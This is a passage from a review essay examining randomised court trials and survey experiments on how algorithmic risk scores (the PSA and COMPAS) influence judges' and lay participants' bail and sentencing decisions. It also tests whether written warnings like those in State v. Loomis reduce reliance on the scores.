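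Chance could easily produce a fall that small, since the margin of error on these raw counts is about 7 points either way. Ben-Michael and colleagues adjusted for the facts of each case, which should narrow the margin, and also found no significant improvement in new arrests, violent arrests or missed hearings. They call their estimates relatively precise. But the printout changed only about 6 percent of decisions on balance, so the improvement would have been hard to detect even if every one of those changes had been right. A small benefit therefore remains possible.

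They are more confident that replacing the commissioner with the county's recommendations would have made things worse. For missed hearings and violent arrests, the recommendations on their own would have produced significantly more errors than his decisions, whether or not he had the printout. Much of this is because the recommendations were stricter, calling for cash bail in about 36 percent of cases when he ordered it in 25 percent. For violent arrests, almost any stricter rule would produce more errors, because 94 percent of defendants had no such arrest and more of them would be given bail needlessly. The comparison also counts a needless bail order as just as bad as a failure to order bail for someone later arrested for violence. Someone who thinks a violent crime is much worse than a needless bail order could reasonably prefer the stricter rule.

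This seems to contradict Angelova and colleagues' finding that most judges did worse than the tool, but the two studies made different comparisons. Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the tool at that judge's own release rate, so a strict local policy could not make the tool look worse. The Dane County comparison tests the recommendations as the county wrote them, so a tool that ranks people better than the commissioner does could still do worse if the county set its cut-offs too low. The commissioner also heard from lawyers on both sides, which most judges in Angelova and colleagues' study did not.

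Imai (2024), in slides also titled *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, reports that following the PSA's recommendations alone would have imposed more needless cash bail on non-white defendants than on white ones.

### Paper decisions in Utah

The Utah trial comes closer to isolating the PSA's effect on the judge. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes how judges in four counties made the first bail decision from a file, without a hearing. The file held the charges and a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, usually a paragraph or two long. Judges could also search for a criminal record online. No lawyer argued for either side, so the PSA could not influence the decision through anyone else's arguments. Whether the judge saw the PSA was randomised by defendant, and the same assignment applied to all of that person's later arrests.

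The data cover 9,855 cases, counting only each person's first arrest during the study. These are the shares of all cases in each group, with the last row being whatever remains after the other three:

| | Judge did not see the PSA | Judge saw the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| PSA advised release, judge released | 13.3% | 18.0% |
| PSA advised release, judge set cash bail | 52.7% | 46.1% |
| PSA did not advise release, judge released | 5.0% | 5.6% |
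| PSA did not advise release, judge set cash bail | 29.0% | 30.3% |

Reliance can be calculated from the table, although *Triage Score* doesn't do this. Judge and tool agree in the first and last rows. Agreement was about 42 percent (13.3 + 29.0) when judges had not seen the PSA and about 48 percent (18.0 + 30.3) when they had. Reliance is the difference of 6 points, with a margin of error of roughly 2 points.

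Nearly all of the effect came from advice to release. When the PSA advised release, judges released defendants in 20 percent of cases (13.3 out of 66.0) without seeing it and 28 percent (18.0 out of 64.1) when they saw it. When it didn't advise release, they released 15 percent without seeing it and 16 percent when they saw it. Judges in Virginia seem to have treated an empty box as a reason to be harsher, but these figures show no similar effect in Utah. But Utah judges were already setting bail for 85 percent of the people the PSA didn't advise releasing, so they had little room to become stricter.

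The two trials give almost the same reliance from very different agreement rates:

| | Dane County | Utah |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement when the PSA was hidden | 69.9% | 42.3% |
| Agreement when the PSA was shown | 75.5% | 48.3% |
| Reliance | 5.6 points | 6.0 points |
| Reliance as a share of the disagreements when the PSA was hidden | 19% | 10% |

Utah judges disagreed with the tool far more often to begin with, and the last row adjusts for this. By that measure, the Dane County commissioner was nearly twice as responsive as the Utah judges.

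The PSA was stricter than the Dane County commissioner and more lenient than Utah's judges, so total releases stayed flat in Dane County but rose from 18.3 to 23.6 percent in Utah. Both results fit Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's conclusion that decision aids have so far had modest effects at most. If the whole printout changes about 6 percent of decisions, a written warning that makes judges discount it could do little at bail, except perhaps at high scores like the 5 in Dane County.

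The extra releases in Utah came with no clear rise in crime. *Triage Score* gives rearrest rates for each kind of case. When these are combined, about 16.3 percent of people were rearrested within two years if the judge had not seen the PSA, and 17.1 percent if the judge had. The 0.8-point difference could easily be due to chance. The PSA also seems to have sorted people by risk better than it did in Dane County. Around 13 or 14 percent of those it recommended for release were rearrested, compared with 22 or 23 percent of the rest.

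Whether the PSA improved decisions in Utah depends on how much harm a bail order does. *Triage Score* compares the two groups under a range of assumptions about harm and finds that decisions made with the PSA look better the more harmful cash bail is assumed to be. Per 100 cases, the PSA led to 5.3 fewer bail orders and perhaps 0.8 more rearrests. If the increase in rearrests is real, then by a rough calculation the PSA was worthwhile if a bail order does at least about a sixth as much harm as a rearrest. If the increase is only chance, the PSA was worthwhile if a bail order does any harm at all.

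*Triage Score* also argues that courts need a different kind of score. A risk score estimates what people will do if released, but it can't distinguish people whom bail would stop from people who would be rearrested anyway. Bail prevents crime only in the first group, which made up about one in twenty defendants in Dane County.

### Few judges, half the scores

The Dane County result mostly reflects the decisions of one commissioner, Hanson. Its margins of error account for chance differences between cases, but not for how another commissioner might have behaved. Hanson liked the PSA, calling it "the best tool I have", and a more sceptical commissioner might have ignored it. The Utah figures pool judges from four counties, so they could combine some who follow the advice closely with others who never look at it.

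Dane County's lawyers may also account for some of the effect. Hanson often asked them why they disagreed with the printout, and he usually ordered a signature bond if the prosecutor agreed to one. A prosecutor who softened a request after seeing a low score would have changed the outcome before Hanson ruled.

The analysis of decision quality has a related problem, because it assumes that the printout affected defendants only through the bail decision. Greiner and colleagues report that Hanson usually mentioned the printout when he announced his decision to the defendant. The county's pretrial office also generally used the recommended level of supervision in cases with a printout, and relied on its own judgement in the others. Either practice could have affected whether defendants came back to court.

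Judges in a trial may also learn from the scores they see. Hanson thought he had become better at guessing a defendant's PSA scores when he had no printout. He could also remember defendants, since someone arrested twice might have a printout at one hearing and none at the next. If he applied what he had learned to the odd-numbered cases, the two groups would look more alike and the trial would understate how much he relied on the PSA. Utah keeps each defendant in one group, which prevents the problem with memory, but judges there could still learn the tool's general pattern.

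Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, describe other ways in which showing scores in only some cases could mislead. Judges like to be consistent, so they may ignore a score that is missing half the time. If a judge uses the PSA only when at least 60 percent of cases come with it, a trial that shows it in 50 percent would find no reliance, even though the judge would use it if every case had one. A trial could also overstate reliance, because a judge who can act on only so many "high risk" labels might respond to them in the trial but ignore them once every case came with a score. Raji and Liu use the Dane County data for simulations, which can't show whether Hanson did either of these things. One remedy is to show the score to different judges at different rates and see whether their reliance changes.

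More trials would help, and several have taken place. The Access to Justice Lab began two in Iowa in 2018, in Polk and Linn counties. The funder asked for results that year, before most of the follow-up. Griffin, Greiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Discussion of Ongoing Efforts to Evaluate the Public Safety Assessment*, replied that they had no credible evidence of an effect in either direction, because too few cases had finished and those that had were probably the simpler ones. The lab does not seem to have published full results for Iowa or Utah. In its *PSA FAQs*, Utah State Courts promised studies in five counties that would also measure days in jail. Days in jail matter because a later hearing can reverse the first bail decision, so the 5-point rise in releases may not have kept people out of jail for long.

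## Experiments with written case descriptions

Researchers can measure how much judges rely on a score in a working court, but they can't change anything about the defendants. In experiments with written cases, they give different people the same case with one fact altered, so any difference in the answers that is too large for chance must come from that fact. The drawbacks are that the decisions don't affect a real defendant and that most of these experiments use members of the public instead of judges.

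### A richer defendant and a poorer one

In *Impact of risk assessment on judges' fairness in sentencing relatively poor defendants*, Skeem, Scurich and Monahan (2020) asked 340 judges with sentencing experience to choose probation, jail or prison for a fictional man convicted of a drug offence. Each judge read one of four versions of the case. The man was either a high-school dropout doing casual construction work or a computer technician with a degree. Half of the versions included a risk assessment, which put both men at the same moderate to high risk.

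Palo Alto University's *The role of risk assessment instruments and algorithms in criminal justice*, a summary of the study, gives the likelihood that judges chose jail or prison:

| | Without risk assessment | With risk assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Poorer defendant | 45.8% | 61.2% |
| Richer defendant | 59.5% | 44.4% |

The assessment raised the incarceration rate by about 15 percentage points for the poorer man and lowered it by about 15 for the richer one. Averaged over the two men, the rate was 53 percent with or without the assessment, so a court that looked only at its totals would have concluded that the assessment had no effect.

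Skeem and colleagues think the reversal happened because poverty, like youth, can make an offender seem less to blame for his crime but more likely to commit another. Without the assessment, judges may have thought mainly about blame and gone easier on the labourer. The assessment turned their attention to his risk of reoffending, and his poverty then counted against him.

Skeem and colleagues also suggest that stereotypes led judges to read the same score as a higher risk when the man was poor. We can't tell these explanations apart from the sentences judges gave. A written warning that raises doubts about a tool's accuracy might correct a misread score, but it would do less to stop a judge thinking about risk once the subject has come up. Skeem and colleagues warn that a score could influence even judges who explicitly reject it.

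If the judges were split evenly, about 85 read each version. By a rough calculation, each 15-point change would then have a margin of error of about 15 points, so neither is strong evidence on its own. The total swing of 30 points would have a margin of about 21, so the evidence for the reversal is stronger. The reversal also held after the researchers accounted for the judges' sex, race, politics and jurisdiction.

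But the researchers had not expected this effect, and it rests on one drug case that they wrote to be a close call between probation and incarceration. They acknowledge that it would probably be weaker in a real courtroom. Virginia's records also give some reason for doubt. Judges there who had the risk result were, if anything, slightly more lenient towards unemployed people, although those people may have had less serious criminal histories.

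### How much a score helps lay people

Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, built a risk tool from the records of 47,141 felony defendants whom courts had released before trial. The tool used five facts about each defendant and was about as accurate as COMPAS or the PSA. In June 2018 they recruited 554 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each person read 25 short profiles of real defendants and estimated the chance that the defendant would miss court or be arrested again. A little over half also saw the tool's estimate.

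Green and Chen scored every estimate, and paid a bonus, with this formula:

accuracy score = 1 − (estimate − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the defendant missed court or was arrested, and 0 otherwise. An estimate of 30 percent earns 0.91 if the outcome is 0, and 0.51 if it is 1.

People's accuracy averaged 0.756 without the tool and 0.786 with it, while the tool alone averaged 0.807. Seeing the tool's estimate therefore closed more than half the gap, but 64 percent of the people who saw it would have done better by copying it.

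In March 2019 they ran a larger experiment with 1,156 people, who read 40 profiles each. For this one, Green and Chen, in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, compared different ways of presenting the estimate:

| What participants saw | Average accuracy score |
|---|---|
| Profile only | 0.750 |
| Profile and tool's estimate together | 0.774 |
| Profile first, then the tool's estimate after they had answered, with a chance to revise | 0.782 |
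| Profile and estimate together, then what the defendant really did | 0.751 |
| Tool alone | 0.803 |

One other group saw the tool's answer already filled in, and another saw an explanation of which facts had raised or lowered the estimate. Neither group did reliably better than people who saw only the estimate.

Feedback eliminated almost all of the benefit. A defendant either misbehaves or doesn't, and after learning the first outcome, many people began answering 0 or 100 percent. The formula penalizes those answers heavily when they are wrong.

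These averages are less impressive when compared with giving the same answer for every defendant. About 32 percent of the defendants in the 2019 experiment missed court or were arrested. Someone who answered 30 percent every time, without reading any profiles, would have averaged about 0.78, slightly better than people who saw both the profile and the tool's estimate, and only about 0.02 worse than the tool. Defendants' behaviour is hard to predict, and lay people are not good at estimating its probability.

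### Black and white defendants

In the 2018 experiment, when the tool's estimate was higher than what others had guessed without it, people moved 68 percent of the way towards it for Black defendants and 54 percent for white defendants. When the tool's estimate was lower, they moved about 60 percent of the way for both groups.

Green and Chen describe the influence of these higher estimates as 26 percent stronger for Black defendants. The estimates raised the predicted risk by an average of 7.5 points for Black defendants and 6.3 points for white defendants, a gap of only about one point that is not statistically significant when each defendant counts once.

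Participants also went above the tool's estimate more often for Black defendants (30 percent of cases) than for white defendants (22 percent). They added risk for things such as earlier arrests and convictions, which were more common among the Black defendants and which the tool had already counted. The defendant's race had no clear effect of its own here. Some bail judges also seem to make the mistake of counting such factors twice.

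The difference between responses to Black and white defendants was larger in the 2019 experiment. When people saw the profile and a higher estimate together, they moved 50 percent of the way towards the estimate for Black defendants but only 12 percent of the way for white defendants. Among people who answered before seeing the estimate, the difference was 7 percentage points instead of 38.

Part of that improvement may come from a difference in measurement. Green and Chen measured how far people in that group moved from their own first answers, but how far people in the other groups moved from other people's average answer. A simpler measure, how far people's final answers were above or below the tool's, avoids this problem. On that measure the racial gap also fell, from 2.3 points to 0.6, so answering first probably helped.

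Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021), in *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions*, looked for the same racial difference among 531 Mechanical Turk participants and didn't find it. Their tool used race as an input, unlike Green and Chen's, so the results don't directly contradict each other. The Dane County trial also found no clear effect on racial differences. These experiments don't establish that judges respond to scores differently depending on a defendant's race, but the danger is worth checking for in court.

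### Knowing when the tool is wrong

Courts that let judges reject a score assume that judges can tell when to reject it. Green and Chen found no sign that their participants could. In the 2018 experiment, the more confident people were, the worse they did, and their ratings of the tool's accuracy were unrelated to how well it had performed on their cases. In the 2019 experiment, people who saw bail cases did not rely more on the estimates that turned out to be better, and in three of the five groups that saw the tool, they relied on those estimates less. Green and Chen argue that the court in *Loomis* therefore expects judges to do something that people can't reliably do.

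This was an extremely hard test, though, because most participants never learned what the defendants did. The profiles contained the five facts the tool used, plus race and gender, and little in them could have revealed a mistake. A judge may also learn that a defendant has just started drug treatment or lost a home. Such facts apparently helped the few judges who beat the tool in Angelova and colleagues' study, though most judges there also had them and did worse than the tool.

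People were better at describing their own reliance. In the 2018 experiment, those who said the tool had influenced them more had generally moved further towards it. Self-reports may therefore have some value, although Kennedy and colleagues found some striking mismatches between what legal professionals said and did.

### How rarely people change a yes-or-no answer

In *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance* (2019), Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi asked 103 people whether each of 50 defendants from Broward County would commit another crime within two years. People answered yes or no, saw a computer program's answer, and could then change their own, which is a bigger step than slightly adjusting a percentage.

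Participants changed 390 of 5,150 answers, or about 8 percent, and 50 of those changes went against the program's advice. Their accuracy rose from 60.2 to 61.6 percent, while the program's was 68 percent. The researchers told every participant the program's accuracy, so the study can't show whether knowing it reduced their reliance on the program.

Agreement with the tool rose from 71.7 to 77.3 percent, the same 5.6-point rise that the Dane County trial found. The exact match is a coincidence, but in both settings people already agreed with the tool most of the time, and the advice removed about a fifth of the disagreements.

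Grgić-Hlača and colleagues conclude that the program was more persuasive when it predicted no new crime, but their counts can also support the opposite conclusion. Before seeing the advice, people had disagreed with 1,149 of the program's "no" predictions and only 309 of its "yes" predictions, so a "no" had many more chances to change an answer. Advice removed about 18 percent of the disagreements over a "no" and 26 percent of those over a "yes", so by that measure the program was more persuasive when it predicted a new crime.

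The researchers then tried to increase reliance on the program by telling new participants, after every case, what the defendant had done. This made no detectable difference. It also didn't matter whether the program's early advice was mostly right or mostly wrong. Each version had only 20 participants, so a modest effect could have gone unnoticed. But participants got far quicker and more complete feedback than judges ever do.

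### Answering before seeing the score

Participants in that experiment gave their own answer before they saw the advice. This lets researchers see whether each person changes their answer, but answering first may also affect how people respond to the advice. Fogliato and colleagues tested this with short descriptions of people sentenced in Pennsylvania. About half of their participants saw the tool's estimate along with the description. The rest answered first, then saw the estimate and could revise their answer.

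People who saw the estimate immediately ended up an average of 16.1 points away from it, compared with 13.3 for people who had answered first. Research on anchoring, the pull of a number that people see early, suggests that those who saw it immediately should have stayed closer. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that people who had already given their own view felt freer to accept help, while the others wanted to show they weren't just copying. They didn't test this explanation.

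Measured reliance also depended on the question. People who answered before seeing the tool's prediction moved their estimates 37 percent of the way towards it when estimating a probability. When asked whether the person would be arrested again, they changed only 10 percent of their answers, and agreement with the tool rose by less than 4 points. Final agreement on this yes-or-no question was the same whether or not people had answered first.

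The difference arose partly because people didn't convert their estimates into predictions consistently. In about a quarter of the cases where they put the risk below 50 percent, they still predicted an arrest. A score can therefore change someone's estimate of risk a lot but barely affect the choice that follows. Bail judges don't normally record an estimate before they see a score, so experiments where people do may exaggerate how much scores change judges' estimates.

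### Experts and lay people in Catalonia

Experiments with the public would be much more informative about courts if professionals used risk tools in the same way. *A Comparative User Study of Human Predictions in Algorithm-Supported Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Portela, Castillo and colleagues, 2022) compared the two groups directly. The study used a machine-learning version of RisCanvi, the tool that Catalonia's Justice Department uses to assess prisoners (Portela and colleagues, 2024, the journal version). The participants were 393 members of the public, 25 data scientists and 29 people with a background in criminology or prison work. They rated the risk of violent reoffending in 11 cases, each described by 23 facts.

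The data scientists and the crime specialists predicted better than the public even before they saw the tool's estimate. But the two groups were about equally accurate, so the advantage may not come from knowing about crime. It could come from education, or from trying harder because they had a professional interest in the study.

The groups differed more in how they used the tool. Crime specialists revised 37 percent of their answers after seeing its estimate, the public 26 percent and data scientists 13 percent. Some of the specialists wrongly believed that the estimates came from the version they used at work, which may have increased their trust.

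These differences are rough estimates, because the study had so few experts and only 11 cases. Portela and colleagues are right that the public is a doubtful substitute for professionals, but their professionals were mostly psychologists and other specialists, not judges.

In group discussions afterwards, the specialists said they regarded a risk above 30 percent as high, while some data scientists did not think even 50 percent was high. So the two groups could agree on a prisoner's risk and still make different decisions about release.

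### Lay participants as stand-ins for judges

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues defend using lay people by arguing that judges have different experience and come from courts with different attitudes to jail, which could distort the results. But random assignment deals with that problem for judges as well as for anyone else, as Skeem and colleagues' study shows. The practical reasons for using lay people are stronger, since judges are few and busy.

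Results for lay people also depend heavily on the set-up. In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020), Lin, Jung and colleagues repeated a well-known experiment in which lay people had predicted reoffending as well as an algorithm. They got the same result under similar conditions, but the algorithms predicted better than people in three other sets of cases.

The short case summaries are a fairly small limitation for studying bail, where judges also decide quickly and with little information. Hearings last only two to five minutes, according to Esthappan, and the judges in the Utah trial worked from a brief police account. The summaries are less realistic for sentencing, where a judge has a presentence report and hears from lawyers, who can point out that a high score mostly reflects old convictions. A bigger limitation for bail is how little attention participants gave each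 case. In the study by Fogliato and colleagues, they spent an average of 15 seconds per case, and half of the assessments took 10 seconds or less.

Participants in most of these experiments also make predictions, whereas judges make decisions. Fogliato and colleagues compared predictions with decisions, using real sentences from Pennsylvania. Among drug offenders, judges incarcerated 68 percent of those convicted of felonies and 21 percent of those convicted of misdemeanours, although nearly equal shares were later arrested again (47 and 45 percent). The judges were responding to the seriousness of the crime, which hardly affected participants' predictions. Experiments with lay people are therefore a poor guide to sentencing, but they are more relevant to bail, where the risk of a missed hearing or a new arrest is supposed to matter most.

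These experiments also took place before AI chatbots came into everyday use. Green and Chen collected their data in 2018 and 2019, and Portela and colleagues finished collecting theirs in July 2021. People who now take advice from computers daily might respond to a score differently.

The personal consequences of a mistake, such as bad publicity or a lost election, are the hardest thing to reproduce in an experiment. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues came closest by using money. Paying people for correct predictions did not make them follow the program more. In two other groups, people earned a small sum whenever they agreed with the program, even if it was wrong, and lost money only if they disagreed and were wrong themselves. People in these groups changed about 14 to 16 percent of their answers, roughly twice the usual rate. Each group had only 20 people, but if judges respond to blame in the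 same way, experiments without consequences will underestimate how much judges rely on scores.

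## Experiments on whether warnings change decisions

Critics of the *Loomis* ruling expected its written warning to fail because judges would trust COMPAS too much. In later experiments, the court's wording did not change lay people's bail decisions, but this may be because the scores had little influence for a warning to remove. Lay people rarely change a yes-or-no answer because of a risk score.

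### Why critics expected the warning to fail

The warning mentions studies that have raised questions about race but doesn't name them or indicate how serious the questions are. The *Harvard Law Review* comment on the case, *State v. Loomis*, argues that judges therefore can't tell how much to discount a score. They couldn't easily find out for themselves, because the formula was secret and there were few studies of such tools. The justices had even refused to let the company behind COMPAS file a brief. The comment also describes pressure on judges to use the scores, which some states require and which the Model Penal Code, an influential set of model criminal laws, endorses.

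A more specific warning was possible even in 2016. The comment cites a 2010 California study, which found that the COMPAS scale for general reoffending met the usual standard of accuracy but the scale for violence did not. Loomis had high scores on both. A judge told of this finding could have discounted his violence score more than his general reoffending score.

Freeman (2016), in *Algorithmic Injustice*, argued that warnings can't overcome automation bias, people's tendency to trust a computer's answer even when they have evidence that it makes mistakes. She compared the warning to telling jurors to forget something they have already heard. The law professor Danielle Citron also raised the objection about automation bias in the week of the ruling, according to *Wisconsin Supreme Court Upholds Use of Sentencing Algorithms, But Recognizes Risks* (2016), a notice from the privacy group EPIC.

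She offers little support for her claim that judges consistently give technology more weight than other evidence. The source she cites describes a fire drill in which people followed a robot away from marked exits. Court data suggest that judges trust technology much less than she claims. Pennsylvania's judges mostly ignored their tool, and the PSA changed only about 6 percent of bail decisions in Dane County and Utah.

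*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) raises a different objection, that the ruling eased the court's worries about COMPAS without reducing the harm the tool could do. On this view, an ineffective warning may be worse than none because it makes the scores look safer to use than they are. The justices upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge said he would have imposed the same one without COMPAS, but that judge had cited the risk scores when he refused probation.

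### How far to lower an 8

COMPAS classes a score of 8 as high risk. Suppose a judge is sentencing a minority offender with an 8 and takes the caution about race seriously. The warning allows the judge to take off one point, which would make the offender medium risk, or four, which would make the offender low risk.

To choose between these options, the judge would need to know how often people with each score reoffend. Suppose 50 percent of minority offenders with a score of 8 reoffend, as do 50 percent of white offenders with a score of 7. The judge could then treat a minority offender's 8 as a 7. If the two groups reoffended equally often at 8, the score would need no correction.

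The caution about the national sample doesn't help a judge tell whether a score is too high or too low. COMPAS scores depend on the comparison group, and Freeman lists eight of these, including men on probation and men in prison or on parole. Someone whose raw result is higher than those of 75 percent of men on probation gets an 8. The same result might be higher than those of only 55 percent of male prisoners, which would make it a 6. Wisconsin's offenders could likewise be more or less risky than the national sample, and the judge learns only that nobody has checked.

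Naming the studies might not have helped much. The court cited an analysis by ProPublica, which the company behind COMPAS disputes. Freeman gives its best-known result: among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had labelled 44.9 percent of Black defendants as higher risk, but only 23.5 percent of white defendants. This may sound like a reason to lower a Black defendant's 8. An invented example with 100 offenders in each group shows why it isn't enough:

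| | Black offenders | White offenders |
|---|---|---|
| High score | 60 | 30 |
| High score and reoffended | 36 | 18 |
| Low score | 40 | 70 |
| Low score and reoffended | 12 | 21 |
| Did not reoffend | 52 | 61 |
| Share of non-reoffenders who had a high score | 46% | 20% |

In both groups, 60 percent of people with a high score reoffend, so a judge who wants an accurate prediction should read the score the same way for everyone. But among people who don't reoffend, the share with a high score is more than twice as large for Black offenders, because more of them have high scores overall. The statistician Andrew Gelman, whom Freeman quotes, similarly says that a system can look unbiased to the judge and biased to the defendant. A judge might want to correct the gap because it is unfair, but doing so would not make the prediction more accurate.

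Figures like these are also easy to misread. Freeman, a legal critic of COMPAS, writes that 47.7 percent of white offenders labelled low risk went on to reoffend, but ProPublica's figure is the share of white reoffenders who had a low-risk label. A busy judge could probably make the same mistake. In the table, 30 percent of white offenders with low scores reoffend (21 out of 70), but 54 percent of white reoffenders had low scores (21 out of 39).

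### What the warning might still do

A vague warning could still prompt a judge to ask why a score is high. The presentence report is also a sensible place for the warning, because most defendants plead guilty and, without a trial, the judge learns most of what they know about a defendant from that report.

Defence lawyers may gain more from the warning. After his sentencing, Loomis called a forensic psychologist, David Thompson, who testified that the court didn't know which population COMPAS had compared him with. Few defendants can afford a witness like that. A lawyer can now make part of that argument by pointing to the warning, which has the authority of the state's highest court.

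Loomis's own case isn't encouraging, though, because the trial judge heard Thompson's criticisms and kept the sentence. But he was reconsidering a sentence he had already imposed, and the same criticisms might have had more effect before sentencing.

Christopher Slobogin, a scholar who wrote about youth and risk scores, told ProPublica that the ruling was unusually sophisticated about the tools' limits. He was less sure that judges could follow its instructions. He said that, all else being equal, a high score will make someone much less likely to avoid incarceration.

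The critics want stronger measures. The *Harvard Law Review* comment suggests excluding tools with secret formulas, or restricting their use until more studies are available. Freeman would prefer courts to stop using COMPAS at sentencing until researchers have studied it properly. She also proposes either giving defendants access to the formula or training judges and having outsiders audit the tool, but she accepts that publishing a biased formula would not remove the bias.

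### The court's wording and seven variations

*Machine advice with a warning about machine limitations* (Engel and Grgić-Hlača, 2021) tested the warning on 878 lay people in the United States with jury experience. The experiment used fifty past cases in which the researchers knew whether the defendant had reoffended within two years.

According to Max Planck Law's summary of the study, *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations*, the warnings changed participants' confidence and their estimates of the likelihood of reoffending, but not their decisions about whether to grant bail. Participants also did not get better at identifying the defendants who went on to reoffend.

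Engel and Grgić-Hlača also varied the conditions:

| What participants experienced | Effect on following the machine's advice in bail decisions |
|---|---|
| The court's warnings, after a first decision without the prediction | None found |
| The warnings in plain language | None found |
| The warnings plus a statement that the machine's accuracy was low | None found |
| The court's warnings, with no first decision | None found |
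| More cases of violent crime, with predictions of general reoffending | None found |
| More cases of violent crime, with predictions of violent reoffending | None found |
| Feedback on outcomes and payment for correct answers | Small and only weakly significant |
| Feedback, payment and strong graphic warnings | Clear reduction |

Some of these variations test the critics' explanations. The plain wording didn't help, which suggests that legal language wasn't the main obstacle. The *Harvard Law Review* comment attributed the problem to the warning's failure to explain how serious the criticisms were, but telling people that the machine was inaccurate didn't change their decisions either. That is some evidence against expecting a more informative warning to work, although people can't work out from a general accuracy figure what to do with a particular score.

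People who have already given an answer might also stick to it out of pride or habit, whatever they read next. The version without a first decision avoids this problem and is closer to what happens in court, and it produced the same result.

### How an estimate can move without a decision

Suppose someone refuses bail whenever she puts the risk of reoffending above 50 percent, and a warning lowers all her estimates by 5 percentage points. Her decision changes only for defendants whose risk she had put between 50 and 55 percent. If her estimates were spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent, the warning would change her decision for 5 defendants in every 100, even though it lowered her estimates for all of them.

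A loss of confidence may change decisions even less, because a person has to grant or refuse bail whether they are 60 or 90 percent sure. Fogliato and colleagues found a similar gap between people's probability estimates and their yes-or-no answers.

Wisconsin's warning applies at sentencing, where a judge has more than two options. A judge who trusts a high score a little less might choose 14 months instead of 15. An experiment that tests only bail decisions can't detect a change like that, so its result is better evidence about whether the warning keeps people out of jail than about whether it shortens sentences.

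One of the court's cautions is also that COMPAS was not designed for sentencing. This has little bearing on a bail decision, so participants could reasonably have ignored it.

### The size of effect an experiment could miss

In the 2019 experiment by Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi, a program's advice raised agreement with its predictions by only 5.6 points. If advice had a similar influence in the later study, a warning that eliminated that influence would lower agreement by about 5.6 points. Most people would call a warning that halved the influence a success, but it would lower agreement by only about 2.8 points.

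Detecting a change of 2.8 points requires many participants. If each of the eight versions had its own participants, the average version had about 110, or fewer if there were separate groups without a warning. Having each person judge many cases would help, but one person's answers tend to be similar, so fifty answers from one person provide much less information than one answer from each of fifty people. With groups this small, the experiment could fail to detect the effect of a warning that halved reliance.

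However, comparisons using several different wordings and settings all found no effect. The court's warning is therefore unlikely to change lay people's bail decisions much, though a small effect remains possible.

The result is weaker evidence about courts where scores strongly influence decisions. If judges changed 30 percent of their decisions because of a score, a warning could affect far more decisions. None of the court studies found reliance that high across all cases.

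### When stronger warnings reduced reliance

Engel and Grgić-Hlača found that graphic warnings, combined with feedback and payment, finally made people less likely to follow the advice. But this was counterproductive, because people followed the advice less when it was closer to the truth.

For a defendant who goes on to reoffend, a prediction of 80 percent is more accurate than one of 60 percent. People who have just read an alarming warning might accept the milder prediction but reject the more confident one, even though it is the better advice. This explanation is a guess. The feedback may also have contributed, because participants who saw a confident prediction fail might have become wary of all confident predictions, including good ones.

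Even a warning that made people equally sceptical of good and bad advice could lead to more mistakes. In the 2019 experiment, participants disagreed with the program in about 28 of every 100 cases before seeing its answers. The answers were yes or no, so exactly one of the two was right in each disagreement. The program was right in 68 percent of all cases and the participants in 60.2 percent, which means that the program was right in about 18 of the 28 disagreements and the participants in about 10. A warning that made people reject the program's advice at random would lose them nearly two correct answers for every mistake it prevented.

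To improve predictions, a warning has to help people recognise when the tool is wrong, which Green and Chen's participants could not do. The few bail judges who beat the tool in Angelova and colleagues' study seem to have used facts that the tool left out. A general caution about secrecy or group data doesn't identify those facts. A note that the tool ignores recent drug treatment, for example, might be more useful, because a judge could check whether the defendant had had any.

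The version with graphic warnings would also be hard to reproduce in a courtroom, because judges aren't paid for correct predictions and don't get such complete feedback.

### A warning about race alone

A smaller experiment tested only the caution about minority offenders. Its 225 participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk and were divided into three groups of 75. Everyone read profiles of the same 40 defendants from Broward County, gave each a risk score, and predicted whether the person would commit another crime within two years. One group saw only the profiles, another also saw each defendant's COMPAS score, and the third also saw the score with the caution printed below it.

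| What participants saw | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Profile | 54.2% |
| Profile and COMPAS score | 51.0% |
| Profile, COMPAS score and caution | 53.5% |

COMPAS was right 65 percent of the time, so people who saw its scores would have done much better by following them. The apparent 2.5-point benefit of the caution could easily be due to chance. By a rough calculation from the published test, the true effect could range from a fall of about 1 point to a rise of about 6.

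Accuracy is also a poor measure of reliance. Suppose a caution leads people to reject ten more of the tool's predictions, of which five were right and five were wrong. Reliance falls, but accuracy stays the same. The caution in this experiment concerned race, so it would most naturally have lowered people's estimates for Black defendants. The overall share of correct predictions can't show whether that happened.

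Participants may have stopped reading the caution, which appeared with all 40 profiles. When the researchers asked participants how they had used the COMPAS scores, nobody mentioned the caution. Some said they had ignored the scores, while others said they had used them as a starting point or to check their own view. Judges who see the same wording in one presentence report after another might also stop noticing it.

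### Anchoring and belief

The same researchers then lowered the COMPAS scores by three points for one group and raised them by three points for another, within the limits of the scale. The information about the defendants was otherwise the same. People who saw the lowered scores gave the defendants an average risk score of 3.88, and people who saw the raised scores gave them 5.96.

The two sets of scores people saw differed by at most six points, so the difference of about two points in their answers was at least a third as large. This helps explain the previous result. A score can strongly influence people's estimates without making their predictions more accurate.

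The researchers attributed this influence to anchoring, in which people start from a number they have just seen and don't move far enough from it. In a 1974 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had people spin a wheel rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then estimate what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The wheel had nothing to do with the question, but people who got 10 guessed 25 percent on average, and people who got 65 guessed 45 percent. In a later study, legal professionals in Germany rolled loaded dice before choosing a sentence for a shoplifter. Those who rolled a low number chose five months on average, and those who rolled a high number chose eight months.

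The *Harvard Law Review* comment raises the same concern about Wisconsin: a judge might lengthen a sentence after seeing a high score without realising why. But a COMPAS score contains some information about risk, whereas dice contain no information about a shoplifter, so any influence they have on the sentence is a mistake. The participants also had no way of knowing that the researchers had altered the score, so it was reasonable to move towards it. The experiment shows that people used the scores, but not that they used them irrationally.

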